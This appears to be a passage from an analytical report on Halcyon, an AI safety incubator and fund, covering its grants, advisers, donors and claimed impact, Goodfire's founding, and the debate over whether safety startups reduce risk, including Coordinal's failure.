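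Clarity AI Research is probably the legal name of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. In *Our Purpose*, Transluce thanks Halcyon Futures and Schmidt Sciences for their support. Transluce launched in October 2024, and Clarity is the only recipient that year whose name suggests AI research. The match remains uncertain because Halcyon could have supported Transluce in a different year.

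If Clarity is Transluce, the $65,000 grant was about 0.6% of the $11 million the laboratory later set out to raise for one year's work. The grant would have covered a larger share of its needs around the launch, when a new laboratory may have to pay its first staff before larger donors decide whether to give.

Granted AI lists Transluce among the companies backed by Halcyon Ventures, but Transluce is a nonprofit, so the fund can't own part of it. The list probably mixes organizations that received grants from Halcyon's nonprofit with companies the fund invested in.

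Manifold for Charity is very probably Manifund, which grew out of the prediction market Manifold. If so, this $20,000 grant is the only one of the three that went to another funder. A grant for general support would normally go towards Manifund's own staff and running costs, and nothing links this one to a particular project on the platform. Seldon and Transluce have both sought money through Manifund, but the grant doesn't show that Halcyon helped to fund them.

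### Shared advisers and mentors

Ryan Kidd connects more of these organisations than anybody else whose roles are public. He works with MATS, Halcyon and Catalyze Impact, and is also a regrantor at Manifund, where he recommends grants from other people's money. He is well placed to tell Halcyon about a founder he has met through Catalyze, or the other way round. That could save both organisations a good deal of searching, but it doesn't mean that they fund anything together.

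Halcyon's mentoring at MATS gives it another way to find people. An investor who has watched a fellow test and abandon ideas for weeks knows more about that person than one who has only heard a pitch. But MATS doesn't promise the fellows investment, and it mentions no payment between itself and Halcyon in its description of the work.

McCormick describes an advisory board at Halcyon Ventures with ties to some of the same institutions that Halcyon has financial ties to. The advisers who helped found the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, could have brought Halcyon into the Alignment Project, but they may have left the Institute before the project began. McCormick doesn't name any of the board's members. He describes one as a former president of Y Combinator, which fits Ralston but also fits others.

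Anthropic invested in Goodfire and backs the Alignment Project, and people who lead its alignment research advise Halcyon Ventures. These advisers are probably among the best judges of whether a safety tool works. But some of the companies Halcyon considers will want to sell to Anthropic, compete with its products or inspect its models, so what the advisers recommend could affect their employer's interests. That is a reason for clear rules on when an adviser must step aside, though it is not evidence that anyone has given biased advice.

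### Coefficient Giving and Halcyon's donors

Coefficient Giving does not appear among the Alignment Project's backers, in either account of Asymmetric's round, or among the investors McCormick named for Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company. One passage in McCormick's interview might hint at a personal connection to Coefficient, though that would not be evidence of a grant. He recalled walking during the Covid pandemic with a friend he described as the world's largest grantmaker in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, giving away more than $100 million a year. Coefficient was already a leading funder of that work, so the friend may have worked there, but McCormick named neither the friend nor an employer.

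Funding some of the same organisations would be only weak evidence that Halcyon and Coefficient cooperate. Coefficient makes so many AI safety grants that any smaller funder in the field is likely to share some grantees with it, even if the two never discuss them. A grant from Coefficient to Halcyon itself would be much stronger evidence of a link.

Such a grant would not be surprising. Halcyon Futures took in about $5.7 million over 2023 and 2024. Only about $100,000 of that was investment income, so donors probably gave most of the rest. An average Coefficient AI safety grant would be almost a third of the total. But several wealthy individuals could have given the whole sum just as easily. McCormick said only that Halcyon has "excellent nonprofit funders".

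Halcyon Futures' full tax returns should name its larger donors, at least for those two years. Most American charities can keep their donors' names private, but private foundations such as Halcyon must disclose their larger donors in their returns. Grantable's summary leaves the donors out.

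## What is known about Halcyon's influence

Halcyon describes its influence mainly by how many organisations it has helped start and how much money they have raised. In October 2025 McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon had started 16 organisations and helped them raise about $250 million in two years. His later profile on Founder Lodge gives more than 20 organisations and more than $300 million. The listing on Granted AI gives 20 organisations and over $350 million, and adds that Halcyon has advised more than 100 people on career changes. All three totals cover two years, though probably not the same two, and none comes with a breakdown.

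It is hard to tell what these totals count. McCormick said in the interview that Halcyon "started" the organisations, while in his profile Halcyon "helped founders launch" them. The profile's wording better fits Goodfire, which Ho and his co-founders started. "Helped them raise" could mean that Halcyon introduced a founder to the investor who led the round, or only that it had advised the founder a year earlier. "Follow-on funding", the profile's term for the money, normally means whatever an organisation raises from others after its first backer, whether or not that backer helped raise it. The totals cover both nonprofits and companies, so they presumably combine grants with equity investment.

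The totals may leave out some of Halcyon's work. Its tax data for 2024 describe that work as helping established leaders found projects or take senior roles at existing organisations. An executive who leaves a bank to run operations at a safety laboratory doesn't found a project and may not raise any money, so the move doesn't add to either total.

### One company's effect on the average

Dividing $250 million by 16 gives an average of about $15.6 million per organisation. This may not reflect a typical Halcyon project, because one large company can raise the average substantially.

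Goodfire is the obvious candidate. It raised $7 million in its seed round and another $50 million in April 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's later *Customer Stories* page puts the total at $59 million. If Halcyon's $250 million includes all of that, almost a quarter of it is Goodfire's. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026. The table shows the average without Goodfire and the average with the new round added.

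| | Total raised | Organisations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCormick's 2025 figures | $250 million | 16 | $15.6 million |
| The same without Goodfire | $191 million | 15 | $12.7 million |
| The same plus Goodfire's 2026 round | $400 million | 16 | $25 million |

The new round would raise the average by 60%, even if the other 15 organisations received no more money. Goodfire would then account for more than half of the total. Neither of the later totals seems to include this round, since adding it to the $250 million would already give $400 million. They probably date from before February 2026 or rely on older figures.

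Even an average of $12.7 million may be far from typical. If one of the other 15 organisations had raised $100 million, the remaining 14 would average $6.5 million. McCormick's secretive data-centre company could plausibly need that much, though he gave no figure. A median, the amount raised by the organisation in the middle of the list, would be much more informative.

The $250 million total is far larger than the roughly $1.85 million Halcyon Futures spent over 2023 and 2024. If Halcyon caused only 1% of it, that would be $2.5 million, more than the nonprofit spent in those two years. This comparison favours Halcyon, but it overstates the case because it leaves out the nonprofit's 2025 spending and the fund's investments, and treats all the money as new to the field. A donor who gives to a Halcyon nonprofit instead of another safety nonprofit adds nothing to the field's resources.

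### Goodfire without Halcyon

A funder's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For illustration, if Goodfire had a 70% chance of existing without Halcyon and a 90% chance with it, Halcyon would deserve credit for 20 percentage points, or $11.8 million of the $59 million. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but some steps in Goodfire's founding look more dependent on Halcyon than others.

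The strongest case for Halcyon's influence is the timing of Ho's departure from RippleMatch. A founder with his record might have managed without a career-transition grant. But a firm offer forces a decision, and this one led to the departure of two colleagues who already knew how to work together. Without it, Ho might have stayed another year or left alone.

Halcyon's influence on Ho's choice of interpretability is less clear. McCormick traces the choice to Halcyon's retreat, but Ho also discussed ideas with other people. The venture firm Work-Bench had known him for years and had backed RippleMatch. In *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, the firm recalls that one of its team worked through ideas with him on a whiteboard in the earliest days, including the future of interpretability. Work-Bench also has an interest in being seen as an early partner,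 so its account needs the same caution as McCormick's, though both could easily be true.

The evidence that Halcyon influenced Goodfire is weakest for its fundraising. Work-Bench joined the seed round and Lightspeed led it, as Deng reported. Lightspeed is a large venture firm with no evident need of Halcyon's help to find startups. The one hint of a Halcyon connection is that Mythos Ventures also invested, and the head of Mythos later introduced McCormick to the podcast's host. McCormick may have brought Mythos to Goodfire, but the two could just as well have met after the investment. A successful founder with an existing investor, a strong technical colleague and a former DeepMind research leader could probably have raised a seed round without Halcyon.

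Even if Goodfire would not exist without Halcyon, Halcyon's contribution to safety is only the difference between Goodfire's research and what its researchers and investors would have done otherwise. McGrath was already a leading interpretability researcher and might have continued the work elsewhere, and the investors would probably have put their money into other AI companies.

That difference could still matter a lot. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire over the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff struggled to understand how the company's own AI had caused security breaches. If Halcyon got such a company started even six months sooner, it did something valuable.

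McCormick would answer doubts about the money by saying that Halcyon mostly supplies connections, and its spending is consistent with this. In 2024 its chief executive and head of operations together received about $478,000 in pay and benefits, more than two and a half times what Halcyon gave in grants. Because Halcyon mainly offers its staff's time and contacts, the size of its grants is a poor guide to its influence.

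Introductions are even harder to evaluate than grants. A founder may remember a dinner that changed their plans and forget the other people who were about to suggest the same thing. Halcyon could learn more by asking people what they plan to do before it advises them, then checking a year later. It could also follow up with people it nearly invited to a retreat and compare them with those it did invite. The comparison would be rough, since Halcyon presumably invites the people it expects most from, but it would be better evidence than memory alone.

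### What people outside Halcyon think

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS made the most developed case for organisations like Halcyon. He argued that the AI safety field gives researchers and writers too much status compared with founders, which pushes potential founders away. He also argued that incubators arrived late and still have lower status than the research organisations they helped to build. He recommended Halcyon to would-be founders, alongside Catalyze Impact, Seldon, EF's def/acc and two others.

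Kidd's evidence comes partly from MATS. Applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, but the number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold. He wants the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, but at 1.25-fold a year it would grow only about sixfold (1.25⁸ ≈ 6). He thinks more founders and training programmes would close the gap, because each new organisation can employ many people.

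Kidd also argued that the scepticism and caution that lead people to take AI risk seriously seldom win over investors. If he is right, Halcyon's approach makes sense, since it starts with people who have already built companies and draws them further into AI safety. He also cited his own experience to answer the objection that great founders need no help. He thinks that without a workshop run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the group behind LessWrong, he would have struggled to make the connections that let MATS grow.

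Kidd declared a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and admitted that he had less evidence for some claims than he would like. He also advises Halcyon, and MATS hosts its mentoring. None of this makes his argument wrong, but he argues for incubators in general and did not assess Halcyon's results.

One commenter replied that AI safety founders ought to be cautious. Venture investors like risk-takers because they can lose only the money they invest, while one big success can make up for many failures. An AI safety organisation can do far more harm than wasting its budget, for instance by speeding up a dangerous technology, so a few successes may not outweigh a bad failure. The commenter also cited the unilateralist's curse. If ten people can each launch a risky project and nine judge it harmful, the tenth may still launch it, and the person most likely to act is the one who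 most underestimates the danger.

Kidd answered that most safety startups could do little harm, because the whole economy is already pushing AI forward. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and for an advocacy group that turned people against the cause. His argument seems right for a company selling insurance or investigating break-ins, but it is less reassuring for Halcyon's most ambitious projects. Halcyon seeks founders who are good at raising money and attracting staff, and those skills would also make a mistaken project bigger. McCormick's preference for projects that would be useful under almost any AI policy offers some protection, if he judges them correctly.

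Other outside mentions contain much less detail. *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a list of resources for founders, quotes Halcyon's own description of itself and misspells its name. *Founder Toolkit* has a one-line entry. These listings show that people in the field know about Halcyon and think founders should too, but their compilers were not trying to test whether it works. There appears to be no public independent evaluation of Halcyon, and no published account of a Halcyon project that failed.

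### Whether safety startups reduce risk

Raising money for a company helps AI safety only if the company makes AI safer, and people in the field disagree about how often that happens. Jacques Thibodeau's *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* (2025) started one such debate. Thibodeau was building Coordinal Research, which aimed to automate safety research, and was unsure whether it should be a company or a nonprofit. He had heard objections to almost everything a safety startup might do, including that testing models could amount to doing the big laboratories' work for free and that automating safety research could speed up AI research of every kind. He found it hard to think of important safety work outside cybersecurity and model testing that would have enough customers.

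Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought that almost all startups are good for the world and that the harmful few are mainly those trying to build extremely powerful AI or speed up AI research. But he added that people who expect such AI are unusually likely to start those companies, because that expectation gives them an advantage over other entrepreneurs. This point applies directly to Halcyon, which looks for able founders who expect AI to change everything.

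Another commenter first claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, but later limited this to companies building general frontier models and conceded that companies offering narrow services were probably beneficial. This left the two sides closer than they had first appeared. Halcyon's known investments are mostly in the less controversial group, companies offering narrow services. One participant named Goodfire as an example of a beneficial startup. Another called interpretability an easy choice, as long as it really improves understanding and does not just seem to.

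Commercial pressure remains a problem even for a company with a good purpose. In describing Goodfire's progress, Work-Bench highlights fewer false statements from language models and a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. These results are useful, but customers would want them whether or not they reduced the risk of losing control of AI. One commenter suggested that a startup could sell someone an option to buy it for $1 billion. The founders would then gain nothing from making it worth more than that, so they would have less reason to chase growth at the expense of safety. Few venture investors would accept this, since they rely on rare, enormous successes, and Goodfire is already valued at more than $1 billion.

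### Coordinal and the missing failures

A list of launches and money raised can leave out failures such as Coordinal's. Ronak Mehta, the project's other founder, took part in Catalyze Impact's pilot and published a frank account of the failure in May 2026. Catalyze Impact's list of its 11 pilot organisations includes Lyra Research, which planned to automate safety research with AI agents. Lyra Research may well be an earlier name for Coordinal.

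Mehta and Thibodeau raised $125,000 in April 2025 from a funder who had turned them down when they pitched through Catalyze. They spent more than half of it on computing and contractors. They parted in October, and Mehta's partnership with another co-founder ended in January 2026. Mehta then spent about $30,000 on computing in a month to improve the system's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches the benchmark's reference solutions. But a friend who tried the product could not work out how to use it. Mehta asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million, and it declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience. By then he was exhausted and had largely given up on the project.

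A total of organisations launched and money raised would still include Coordinal as one organisation and $125,000, but would leave out its closure, the founders' lost time and the work they could have done elsewhere. Mehta estimated that paying industry rates for his three jobs would have cost nearly $1 million a year. He also found that the big AI companies kept building the same tools faster, so Coordinal might have changed little even if it had survived.

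Coordinal was not a Halcyon project, and Halcyon might have avoided some of its problems by choosing more experienced founders and introducing them to donors early. Still, it would be surprising if all of Halcyon's 20 or so organisations had survived. If each had a 90% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 did would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A few closures would not reflect badly on Halcyon, since an incubator that never had any would probably be backing projects that were too safe.

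Mehta suspects that a grant too small for the work can do harm, because it keeps founders going without giving them a real chance to succeed. This concern is relevant to how Halcyon gives money. A career-transition grant avoids the problem if it only buys time to choose a project, but the founder soon needs funding for the project itself.

### A shortage of organisations

The case for incubators may be getting stronger. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, argued in 2026 that AI safety will soon have more money than its organisations can use well. It cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned charitable spending, much of it initially meant to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. Using that money well requires organisations that can hire people and run projects, and new ones take time to build.

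EA Funds thinks the number of founders depends partly on how risky it is to try. Someone with a secure job may not risk months of fundraising, but might leave if early money were reliable. McCormick reasons similarly about career-transition grants. EA Funds has an interest in this conclusion, since it was raising money for a new Transformative AI Fund that would make small, early grants. The fund had only about $1 million to start with. Its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average.

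If EA Funds is right, the number of sound organisations Halcyon starts will matter more than the money they raise. Good founders will find it easier to get funding without Halcyon, so Halcyon will deserve less credit for each extra dollar they raise. Persuading a capable executive to found an organisation will be worth more, because capable executives will be scarcer than money.

Halcyon would still be small relative to the need. McCormick's 2025 figures work out at about $7.8 million a year for each organisation, so it would take around 128 organisations of that size to absorb $1 billion a year. Halcyon was helping to start about eight a year. Much more funding would also make it easier for weak projects to survive, so Halcyon would need to be more willing to tell founders to stop.
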